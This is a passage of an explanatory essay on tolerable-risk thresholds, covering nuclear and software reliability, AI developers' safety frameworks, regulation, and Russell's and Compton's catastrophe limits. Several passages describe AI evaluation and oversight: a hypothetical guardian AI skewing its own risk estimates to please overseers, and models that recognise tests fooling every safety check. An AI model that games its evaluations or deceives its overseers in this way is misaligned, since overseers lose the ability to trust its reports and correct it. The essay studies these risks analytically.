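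So we can't tell from the record whether reactors meet the target. If we count three accidents, the record is consistent with any true rate from about 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 32,000 per reactor-year. But it is evidence against much lower estimates for past reactors. If their average rate had been 1 in 100,000, the chance of three separate accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would have been about 1 in 900.

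### How long a clean record has to be

A perfect record would not settle the matter quickly either. If the yearly chance of failure is *p*, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below *p*, the record must be long enough that a system failing at rate *p* would have had no more than a 5 percent chance of surviving it. That requires

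e^(−*pn*) ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ 3/*p* approximately

For a target of 1 in 10,000 a year, the record must cover 30,000 years without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 years. The world's 440 or so reactors could accumulate 30,000 reactor-years without a failure in just under 70 years, if engineers changed nothing important during that time and one reactor's experience applied to the others.

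A guardian AI would have only one world to protect, so it could not pool its experience in this way. Goertzel's AI Nanny would hand over power within 200 years. If no catastrophe happened in that time, its record would show only that the yearly risk had been below 3/200, or about 1 in 67. Even that holds only if conditions stay constant, and the Nanny's job would be to deal with new technologies as they appeared.

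### Two results about software

Aircraft engineers ran into the same limit when computers took over flight controls. Their usual standard was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. By the formula above, testing whether a system met this standard would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years.

In "Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems" (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked whether a more flexible use of the evidence would help. Suppose testers start with no strong opinion about a program's failure rate and then watch it run for *t* hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another *s* hours is

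*t* / (*t* + *s*)

When *s* equals *t*, this is one half. Testers who see no failures in a thousand hours can therefore be only 50% confident that the next thousand will also be free of failures, which is very far from one failure in a billion. They could conclude that the system was that reliable only if they were almost convinced of it before testing. Littlewood and Strigini found that adding evidence of good engineering practice, or of earlier products' reliability, helped but was not enough to support such a claim.

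Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, also in 1993, argued that running several programs written by separate teams, and letting them check one another, does not remove the need for impractically long tests. Suppose two programs each fail once in 10,000 hours. If their failures are unrelated, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But testers would have to watch for joint failures for 300 million hours to confirm that the failures are unrelated. It is also unsafe to assume that they are. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same program. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than would be expected by chance, because different people had made mistakes in the same difficult places.

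None of this shows that extremely reliable software is impossible. Airliners with computerised controls have since flown hundreds of millions of hours, and software has rarely been to blame for a crash. But regulators had to approve those aircraft before that safety record existed.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

When a direct test is impossible, confidence has to come from an argument, and arguments can contain mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows for very small risks. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. An expert who calculates a risk of one in a billion has calculated P(X|A), the probability of X if A is true. The probability that matters is

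P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or one in a million, a thousand times the expert's figure. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the second term, so further improvements to the expert's figure would make no practical difference. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No argument is reliable enough for such a number to be anyone's real estimate.

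The chance of a flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received the scrutiny given to those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They say an argument can fail because the background theory is inadequate, because the model leaves something out, as it would if the event tree omitted the flood, or because somebody makes a slip in the calculation. Hospital staff get about 1 or 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. If a careful analyst makes a mistake in only 1 of every 1,000 simple calculations, an assessment with 20 of them still has a 2 percent chance of containing one.

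One objection is that doubt about an argument could just as well mean that the risk is lower than the expert thinks. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary probabilities. But when the estimate is one in a billion, the true risk can hardly be much lower, so almost any mistake that matters means the risk is higher than estimated.

A harder problem is that nobody knows P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. If that chance were only one in a million, the total in the example would be about two in a billion, and the expert would have been nearly right. The formula is therefore better for working out how much confidence a target requires than for producing a new estimate. For example, if a flawed argument would leave a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe, the argument may have no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed to meet HSE's broadly acceptable level of one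 in a million.

A second, independent argument can help a great deal, since both would have to fail. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, provided that they do not share an assumption. Butler and Finelli found this condition impossible to verify for software.

### Passing the test and finding the faults

After Fukushima, Japan adopted much stricter safety rules for its reactors. *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan* (Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues, 2026) reports that power companies now estimate the frequency of core damage at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million per reactor-year. For particular external events, such as earthquakes and tsunamis, their estimates range from 1 in 10 million down to 1 in 10 billion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a tsunami model is badly wrong and that the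 true frequency is then 1 in 10,000. That possibility alone would add a risk of 1 in 10 million, a thousand times the lowest estimate.

Besides mistakes, Zheng and colleagues worry that if Japan made one in a million the target, companies might adjust their assumptions, perhaps without realising it, until their estimates met it. They call this the "curse of 10⁻⁶". Japan's regulator gives general comments on the companies' assessments but does not rigorously check them, so it might not notice.

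Yet the paper's eight authors want more risk assessment. Seven of them have worked for Japan's nuclear research agency, the country's decommissioning fund or the University of Tokyo. They regard risk assessment as an engineering tool for finding hidden weaknesses, and think a fixation on the final number would spoil it. They also blame Fukushima partly on Japan's reluctance to include such assessments in its rules, which left plants dependent on assumptions that ignored rare external events.

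Defenders of the method argue that it can rank weaknesses even when its total is unreliable. If every estimate in a tree is ten times too low, the most dangerous branch still ranks first. The Reactor Safety Study's overall figure lost official backing, but its warning about small leaks was sound. Later assessments drew attention to losses of all electrical power, and in 1988 the NRC required American plants to prepare for them. However, the ranking omits any hazard that analysts have overlooked.

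This defence helps a guardian AI decide what to do next, but not when to stop. A ranking could show that closing one laboratory would remove more risk than watching ten others. To apply the rule R(*a*) ≤ θ, however, the AI needs the total risk, which is the least reliable number the method produces.

### How far risk estimates for AI have come

Risk estimates for AI are much less developed than those for reactors. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the field as "still in its infancy". Eight of its nine authors work at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management. The paper defines risk modelling as building scenarios that lead from a hazard to a harm, then estimating how likely and how severe each one is. Published scenarios usually cover one area, such as cyberattacks, and rarely follow the whole path from hazard to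 harm.

Most published measurements cover what AI systems can do, which Touzet and colleagues treat as an input to a risk estimate. A test might show that a system can explain how to make a dangerous virus. To estimate deaths, an analyst also needs to know how many people would try to make it, whether they could get the materials, and who might stop them. Analysts have little historical data for estimating these factors, and they often neglect the links between them. They also lack anything like a reactor's blueprint, because developers train AI systems on data instead of designing each part.

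Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they surveyed, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probabilities with firm guarantees against the worst events. They recommend research into AI systems that developers could prove safe. A proof would rule out some errors of calculation, but someone would still have to check that the proven property was the one that mattered.

Developers do write safety cases, a practice that began in Britain's nuclear industry. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI safety cases tend to rely on tests of a finished system. Aircraft engineers also argue from decisions they made throughout the design, so tests are only part of their case. Relying on tests is a serious weakness because a clean test record can prove little about rare failures.

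In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five AI companies' safety frameworks, in versions from December 2023 to March 2025. None of the frameworks stated an acceptable level of residual risk or a process for estimating probabilities. Collman and colleagues want companies to publish numbers, even if only guesses, so that others can criticise them. The guesses would be rough because, as Cotra (2026) explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, and it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

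Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, grades the main claims in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) in words. It considers it "very unlikely" that its models have undiscovered severe, pervasive misalignment (harmful aims that affect their behaviour generally). It supports this claim with four arguments, but grades each only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Their combined strength depends on whether they could fail together. If four checks each miss a fault 1 time in 5 and their misses are unrelated, all four miss it 1 time in 625. If a model that recognises tests can fool every check, all four could miss it as often as 1 time in 5. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

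METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

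Their main reason for reassurance would not apply to a guardian, which must be very capable to do its job. Outside reviewers also sometimes disagree with a company about whether it has crossed a threshold. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the models available in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes the evaluators' main conclusions but not most of the evidence they found most informative, which Anthropic redacted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

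### When the guardian does its own sums

A guardian AI would probably be the only party able to estimate whether it had met its own threshold. To calculate R(*a*), it would have to assess every route to catastrophe, including technologies people did not yet understand, and predict how well its own interventions would work. If humans could do this reliably, they would have less need for a guardian.

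Reactor operators also assess themselves, but inspectors can examine the plant, and a pump cannot influence the report about it. Collman and colleagues point out that in mature industries the system under assessment cannot actively subvert the assessment. A guardian could, and it might do so without intending to deceive if its training had rewarded estimates that pleased its overseers, much as a target might tempt a Japanese power company to produce favorable estimates.

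Using another AI as a checker would help only if the two did not make the same mistakes, and systems trained on similar data by similar methods may well make the same ones. Anthropic's report includes Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment. Such a review may catch errors, but it is not independent evidence about Claude.

Human overseers could still verify parts of a guardian's case. HSE's inspectors could discover that overfill alarms were out of order without recalculating the risk to Canvey Island. Overseers could also check whether a laboratory that the guardian called dangerous had the equipment it described, but they could not easily check the probability it attached to that laboratory. If the guardian's estimates were ten times too low, it would stop restricting people while the true risk was still ten times θ. If they were ten times too high, it would continue until the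 true risk was a tenth of θ, and its overseers would have no better estimate to justify telling it to stop.

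## Has anyone set tolerable-risk figures for AI?

American regulators published safety goals for reactors even though they thought risk estimates were too uncertain to use in licensing. No regulator appears to have done the same for AI by setting a yearly probability of catastrophe that developers must stay below. Developers have published their own thresholds since 2023, but most describe what a model can do rather than how likely it is to cause harm. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has offered a tolerable-risk figure for human extinction in interviews.

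### Compute, capability and risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish three things that a limit on AI could measure.

- A compute threshold counts the calculations that go into training a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on developers of models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train.
- A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as guiding a user through the acquisition of a biological weapon. A developer whose model reaches it must add safeguards or stop.
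- A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. It might state that the chance of criminals using a model to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

Compute is easy to measure but is a poor measure of harm. Risk is what people care about, but it depends on how many people would misuse a model, how skilled they are and how well society can defend itself. Governments hold much of the intelligence about such people, while companies know what their models can do, so neither has all the information needed to estimate the risk. Developers mostly use capability thresholds because they can test a model's abilities themselves before releasing it.

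Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk to accept, then model the ways its system could lead to harm, and finally work out which capability would push the risk over the limit. Suppose a company will accept a rise of 1 in 10,000 in the yearly chance of a major biological attack, and expects 20 groups a year to try to use its model for one. For small probabilities,

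added yearly risk = number of groups × added chance of success for each group

so the model may raise each group's chance of success by no more than 1 in 200,000. The capability threshold is the level of skill in biology that would do this. If 200 groups were trying, a model just below the threshold would create ten times the risk the company meant to accept, and no test of the model would reveal the mistake.

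The NRC made a similar calculation when it derived a target for large releases from deaths near a plant, but it had detailed risk assessments of real plants. AI companies have nothing comparable, so Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them.

They still see advantages in stating a limit. A limit on expected deaths applies equally to cyberattacks and engineered diseases, so a company can avoid being strict about one and lax about the other. A company that sets its limit in advance also can't decide after seeing a worrying result that the risk is acceptable. The company could still produce a low estimate to meet the limit, a temptation that worries some Japanese nuclear researchers. One remedy is to have different assessors evaluate each stage of a biological attack, from the first idea to the release, so that no single assessor controls the total.

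Capability thresholds would be little use for deciding whether to switch on a guardian AI, because it would need dangerous capabilities to do its job. Its designers would have to argue directly about risk.

### Where a number could come from

Koessler and colleagues found that regulators mainly choose an acceptable level of risk by looking at the risks people already take, copying other industries, or comparing costs with benefits. Copying works reasonably well for individual risk, where many regulators use 1 in a million a year, but badly for large accidents. In one survey of industries and countries, the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million a year to 1 in 100 billion, so a developer could defend almost any figure by choosing which industry to copy.

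Weighing AI's risks against its benefits is also difficult because the benefits are hard to measure. Maritime regulators used airlines' revenue to measure aviation's benefits, calculated the benefit per death, and applied that ratio to shipping. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, since a scientific discovery made with AI may be worth far more to society than the developer earns from it.

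A company must also decide what baseline to compare its risk with. If criminals already launch cyberattacks, it makes sense to count only the attacks that a new model adds. The company must then decide whether the baseline includes competitors' models. Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 and ten companies each allow themselves to add 1 in 10,000. If each adds that much, together they double the risk without any of them exceeding its limit. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies might each behave recklessly partly because they expect the others to.

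### The EU's Code of Practice

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, which they could define by model capabilities. The EU has since used a similar approach in its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the AI Act, but signing is not conclusive proof.

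For each large-scale, or "systemic", risk that the Code specifies, a signatory must define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. The definitions may also include risk estimates. The signatory must justify why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, allow a safety margin for faulty tests and safeguards that fail, and proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. Signatories must separately estimate the probability and severity of harm, but may do so in words, such as "unlikely" and "high".

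The developer therefore chooses the standard and also judges whether its model meets it. A British nuclear operator also makes its own safety case, but against ONR's published targets. Behrens and Özcan found in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, and that companies must then demonstrate safety. They describe AI risk management as mainly self-governance.

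The EU can at least challenge a developer's choice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office their full frameworks and a detailed justification for releasing each model, including the conditions that would invalidate it. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures.

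Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, objects that the Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over and cannot easily compare. Developers decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing, but nobody requires them to disclose that these are decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would expose such choices without dictating them. It would make developers' tolerances easier to compare, but would not set a limit on acceptable risk.

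### Laws and proposals in the United States and Britain

American states have also focused on disclosure. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own safety frameworks. The fines give developers a reason to follow their frameworks, but also to word them vaguely.

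A federal proposal has already led to an argument about how many deaths are acceptable. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic had given lawmakers a draft that would let the government act against advanced models only when the risks were imminent and catastrophic. The headline was a question about whether 50 people could be put at risk before the government could step in, and critics complained that technology firms would be dictating "acceptable body counts". A number of victims alone is not a tolerable-risk figure, because it doesn't specify how likely the harm must be.

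Britain has no figure for AI either, although HSE has limits for other hazards. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed ten gaps in the country's approach to AI. The first was the need to "define the harms and acceptable risks".

### What twelve developers say they will tolerate

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025), scores the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework scores 0 percent on a criterion if it does not mention the subject, 50 percent if it covers it moderately with important gaps, and 100 percent if it meets the highest possible standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "may consider". The researchers weighted the criteria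 by importance and checked one another's scores.

Overall scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The best scores for setting a risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept, were 22 percent for Meta, 16 percent for OpenAI and 13 percent for xAI. Several companies described harms they wanted to prevent, but none combined severity with a probability.

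| Developer | Harm described | Score for the description | Probability it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Specific outcomes for each type of risk, such as widespread economic damage from fraud | 75 percent | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | At least 50 percent | Not stated |
| xAI | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | 50 percent | Not stated |
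| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", without a definition | 10 percent | Not stated |

HSE's criterion for large accidents specifies both the size of the harm (50 deaths) and its frequency (1 in 5,000 a year). OpenAI and xAI specify only the size of the harm. Without a frequency, nobody can tell whether a company would release a model with a 1 in 100 chance of causing that harm or would require a chance as low as 1 in a million.

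Stelling and colleagues also found that Anthropic and OpenAI had reserved the right to consider what competitors do. Anthropic said in its policy that it might lower its requirements if another developer had a similarly dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own model would then add little risk. HSE's upper limits do not depend on what other companies do, so a chemical company cannot expose its neighbours to a risk of more than 1 in 10,000 a year even if the plant next door already does.

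The overall scores depend on SaferAI's idea of a good framework, which its staff helped develop and call aspirational. The scores also reflect published promises rather than conduct, so a careful company that writes little would score badly. The finding about probabilities is more reliable, because anyone can check whether a document contains a probability, and it agrees with the smaller review by Collman and colleagues. But the assessment covers Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

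### Russell's 1 in 100 million

Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, derives his figure from nuclear power. In a December 2025 interview with Whitworth (*We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*), he reasoned that if the acceptable chance of a meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. Shortform's summary of a podcast from the same month gives his limit as 1 in 100 million a year.

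Russell's argument starts from a figure for reactor meltdowns and adds a judgement that extinction should be 10 to 100 times rarer. The reactor figure does not match regulators' targets. Behrens and Özcan put the acceptable frequency of core damage at 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year in the United States and 1 in 100,000 in France. Russell's reactor figure is 1,000 times stricter than the American target and 100 times stricter than the French one. It is also far below the historical rate of severe accidents.

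Russell does not always start from the same figure. In *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Koch reports that Russell gave a talk in Munich using 1 in a million for a meltdown and 1 in 100 million for extinction. The table applies Russell's factors of 10 and 100 to each starting figure.

| Acceptable yearly risk of a meltdown | Extinction 10 times rarer | Extinction 100 times rarer |
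|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (United States) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 (France) | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1 million (Russell in Munich) | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 10 million (Russell to Whitworth) | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 billion |

The regulators' targets also apply to a single reactor, whereas extinction is a risk to the whole world. If each of the world's 440 or so reactors only just met the American target, a core would melt somewhere in the world about once every 23 years.

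If Russell's argument started from the American target, it would permit a risk of extinction 1,000 times higher than he proposes. But his factor of 10 to 100 is surprisingly small, given that the meltdowns at Fukushima caused no prompt deaths from radiation and extinction would kill over eight billion people. Because his premise is too strict and his factor looks too lenient, the limit he proposes could be reasonable, but the comparison with reactors does not establish it. It is one scientist's judgement, like the physicist Arthur Compton's wartime limit on the chance of an atomic bomb destroying all life.

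Russell told Whitworth that current AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. The interview also quotes AI company leaders who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, which would be at least 10 million times Russell's limit. The interview does not explain the difference, but Russell may have had a yearly rate in mind, since his factor fits a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, or roughly 10 percent over a century. Even if his limit were a thousand times too strict, a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year would still be at least 100 times the corrected limit.

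### The democratic objection

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that a society should decide by democratic deliberation how much risk to human life it will bear. They say governments have failed to do this for AI, and AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have taken over the decision. They draw on Chauncey Starr, who held that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risk. Starr regarded experts in decision-making positions as a sign of an autocratic society.

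Their main concern is military AI. They argue that its promoters cite a supposed arms race with China, and speculative "existential" risks, to excuse systems that would fail the established safety standards for defence equipment. This reasoning treats likely harm to soldiers and civilians as acceptable for the sake of staying ahead. A guardian AI could reason similarly and excuse almost any harm by pointing to a larger catastrophe that it might prevent.

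Nuclear targets were set less democratically than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest. Starr recommended an upper limit, experts drafted the first American goals, and in Britain regulators rather than ministers chose the levels. But public bodies then adopted those figures and invited comments on them. Stelling and colleagues found no AI developer that documents how it sets its risk tolerance, and almost none that seeks outside guidance on it.

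Russell makes a similar complaint, though he holds the opposite view of existential risk. He asks who gave the people hurrying to build superintelligent AI the right to risk everyone's extinction without asking them. He also wants developers to prove, before release, that the risk of losing control is below a defined threshold. He could therefore agree with Khlaaf and Myers West that developers should not set their own limits, while disagreeing with them about which dangers need limits.

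### Is the nuclear comparison sound?

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD held a meeting of AI developers and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the OECD's blog post about the meeting, has a section headed "Beware the analogy". Some participants said the risks of advanced AI are hard to estimate because it keeps changing, has little history of accidents and can serve almost any purpose. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

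That reply addresses the shortage of accidents better than the range of uses. When Farmer proposed his limit line, reactors had little operating history, but engineers knew what a reactor was for and could list the parts that might fail. A developer who releases a general-purpose model does not know what people will try to do with it. This would be less of a problem for a guardian AI with a narrow mandate, although its designers would still have to predict the methods it might use.

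Participants also warned that a precise probability can hide the value judgements behind it. The NRC's 0.1 percent is an example. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that the field has no stable scientific consensus and that its practices often fit poorly with established risk management. Anyone who published a figure now would do so before experts had agreed on how to estimate the risk.

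### Rough figures or hidden ones

Supporters of explicit figures answer that companies accept some risk whether or not they state a number. Koessler and colleagues point out that releasing a model might mean accepting, for example, a 0.01 percent increase in the chance that somebody acquires a biological weapon. If the company does not state the figure, outsiders have to infer it from the company's safeguards. Stelling and colleagues add that publishing a tolerance lets outsiders see if the company later weakens it. xAI dropped specific capability thresholds from its draft framework when it issued the final version in August 2025, and critics could object because they had both versions.

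A rough figure might also make an arbitrary choice look scientific, or become a minimum standard that companies see no reason to exceed. These dangers are greater when the company proposing the figure benefits from a lenient one. Koessler and colleagues therefore encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds now, but think regulators have the most legitimacy to define them. American reactor policy developed in a similar order, from an advisory committee's trial figures to the NRC's final policy, although the committee, unlike an AI developer, had no product to sell.

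## What do the criteria say about a risk to everyone?

HSE wrote its limits for people who work in dangerous plants or live near them, and the NRC wrote its goals for people who live near reactors. Applying the same formulas to the deaths of all 8.2 billion people gives results that differ by a factor of more than a billion billion.

### Extending the limits to 8.2 billion deaths

If an event would kill everyone, each person's yearly risk of dying from it equals the yearly chance of the event, and the expected deaths per year are that chance multiplied by 8.2 billion.

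| Criterion | Highest yearly chance it would allow | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's limit for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 |
| HSE's broadly acceptable level | 1 in 1 million | 8,200 |
| The NRC's objective for prompt deaths | 1 in 2 million | 4,100 |
| HSE's 50-death criterion, extended with α = 1 | About 1 in 10¹² (a trillion) | 0.01 |
| HSE's 50-death criterion, extended with α = 2 | About 1 in 10²⁰ | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
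| The Dutch line | About 1 in 7 × 10²² | 1 × 10⁻¹³ |

An average of 820,000 deaths a year is fewer than the roughly 1.2 million on the world's roads. But road deaths happen every year, while this event would probably not happen for thousands of years and would then kill everyone. A limit on individual risk ignores that difference.

Unlike an individual limit, an F-N line gets stricter as the number of deaths rises. For an accident that kills 100 people, HSE's individual limit and its extended line with α = 1 are both 1 in 10,000 a year. At 8.2 billion deaths, the line is 82 million times stricter than the individual limit. Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million a year, which would allow 82 expected deaths a year, falls between the two.

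The extended line is hard to trust, though. HSE anchored it at 50 deaths, and the world's population is 164 million times that number. HSE doubted that the line was valid even for a burst dam. The choice of α also matters far more this far from the anchor point. Changing α from 1 to 2 makes the limit ten times stricter for an accident that kills 500 people and 164 million times stricter for one that kills everybody.

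The limit in even the most lenient row is well below the odds of catastrophe that people now quote for AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the alarm in September when millions of people learned that leading AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent, and sometimes far higher. A 10 percent chance spread over a century is still about ten times the yearly limit HSE sets for a single neighbour of a chemical plant.

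### Compton's three in a million

One scientist may have actually set a limit of this kind. In 1942 Edward Teller asked a group of about eight physicists at Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air. He suggested that the heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing enough energy to make others fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. J. Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to go and tell his superior, Arthur Compton.

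Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who was in the group and later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Bethe recalled working out that the reaction was "incredibly unlikely" and quickly convincing Teller and Oppenheimer. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up a fuller calculation in 1946. They exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure, and still found that hot air would lose energy at least 1.6 times as fast as fusion could supply it. They did not quite rule out that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and called for further work.

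The public learned of a numerical limit in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck wrote in a Sunday supplement about a conversation with Compton. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, but that calculation put the chance slightly lower, so the work continued. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage.

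After a radiation physicist repeated Buck's figure, Bethe wrote in 1976, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and he told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations. Philip Ball, in Nautilus, doubts how much of the interview took place, because many of the remarks it attributes to Compton match his 1956 memoir almost word for word.

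However, Compton lived until 1962 and apparently never corrected the story. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent infers from this that Compton probably did say it, since otherwise he would have wanted to defend himself against a charge of gambling with humanity. Kent also asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, and Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

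These accounts are compatible if the estimate is treated separately from the limit. The estimate cannot be right as Buck reported it, because no probability can be derived from the 1946 calculation. Compton may still have believed that three in a million was about as much risk as the project could justify. For the 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that risk amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, according to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*. The risk is also about 700,000 times what HSE's extended line would allow in a year for a population of that size. Compton was deciding in wartime and feared that Germany would get the bomb first, and HSE accepts that people may tolerate more risk in war than in peace.

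Two later articles give the number as one in three million, which is nine times stricter. One is Horgan's, and the other is a PC Gamer report on a proposal by the physicist Max Tegmark and three students that AI developers should calculate the chance of losing control of an advanced system before they release it.

### The collider and the Moon

Physicists faced a similar question in 1999, this time in public. Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the trouble seems to have begun when the physicist Frank Wilczek, writing in *Scientific American* to calm a worry about black holes, added that the collider might conceivably produce "strangelets". He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment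 Risk* (2016), the remark brought a surge of media inquiries.

A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter made partly of strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. A positively charged one would be harmless, but a negatively charged one would attract and absorb a nucleus. It might then become negative again and repeat the process until it had consumed the Earth. This would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it to last long enough to come to rest, the collider to be able to make them, and their preferred charge to be negative. Experts thought each of these conditions unlikely.

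Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, relied mainly on theory, but they also looked for evidence that did not depend on it. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for about five billion years, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter. This gives an upper bound on the risk:

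bound = collisions planned at RHIC ÷ comparable collisions the Moon has survived

RHIC was to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. The number of similar collisions the Moon has survived depends on which ones count as comparable to RHIC's. The figures below allow for strangelets that would have broken up in the lunar soil.

| Lunar collisions that count | Number survived | Bound on the risk over ten years |
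|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at lower energies than RHIC's | 10²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Gold on iron, at lower energies | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1 |

The physicists took the first row most seriously because they expected strangelets to form more readily at lower energies and iron to behave much like gold. If we count only the closest match to RHIC, the Moon's survival gives a probability bound of 1, which rules nothing out.

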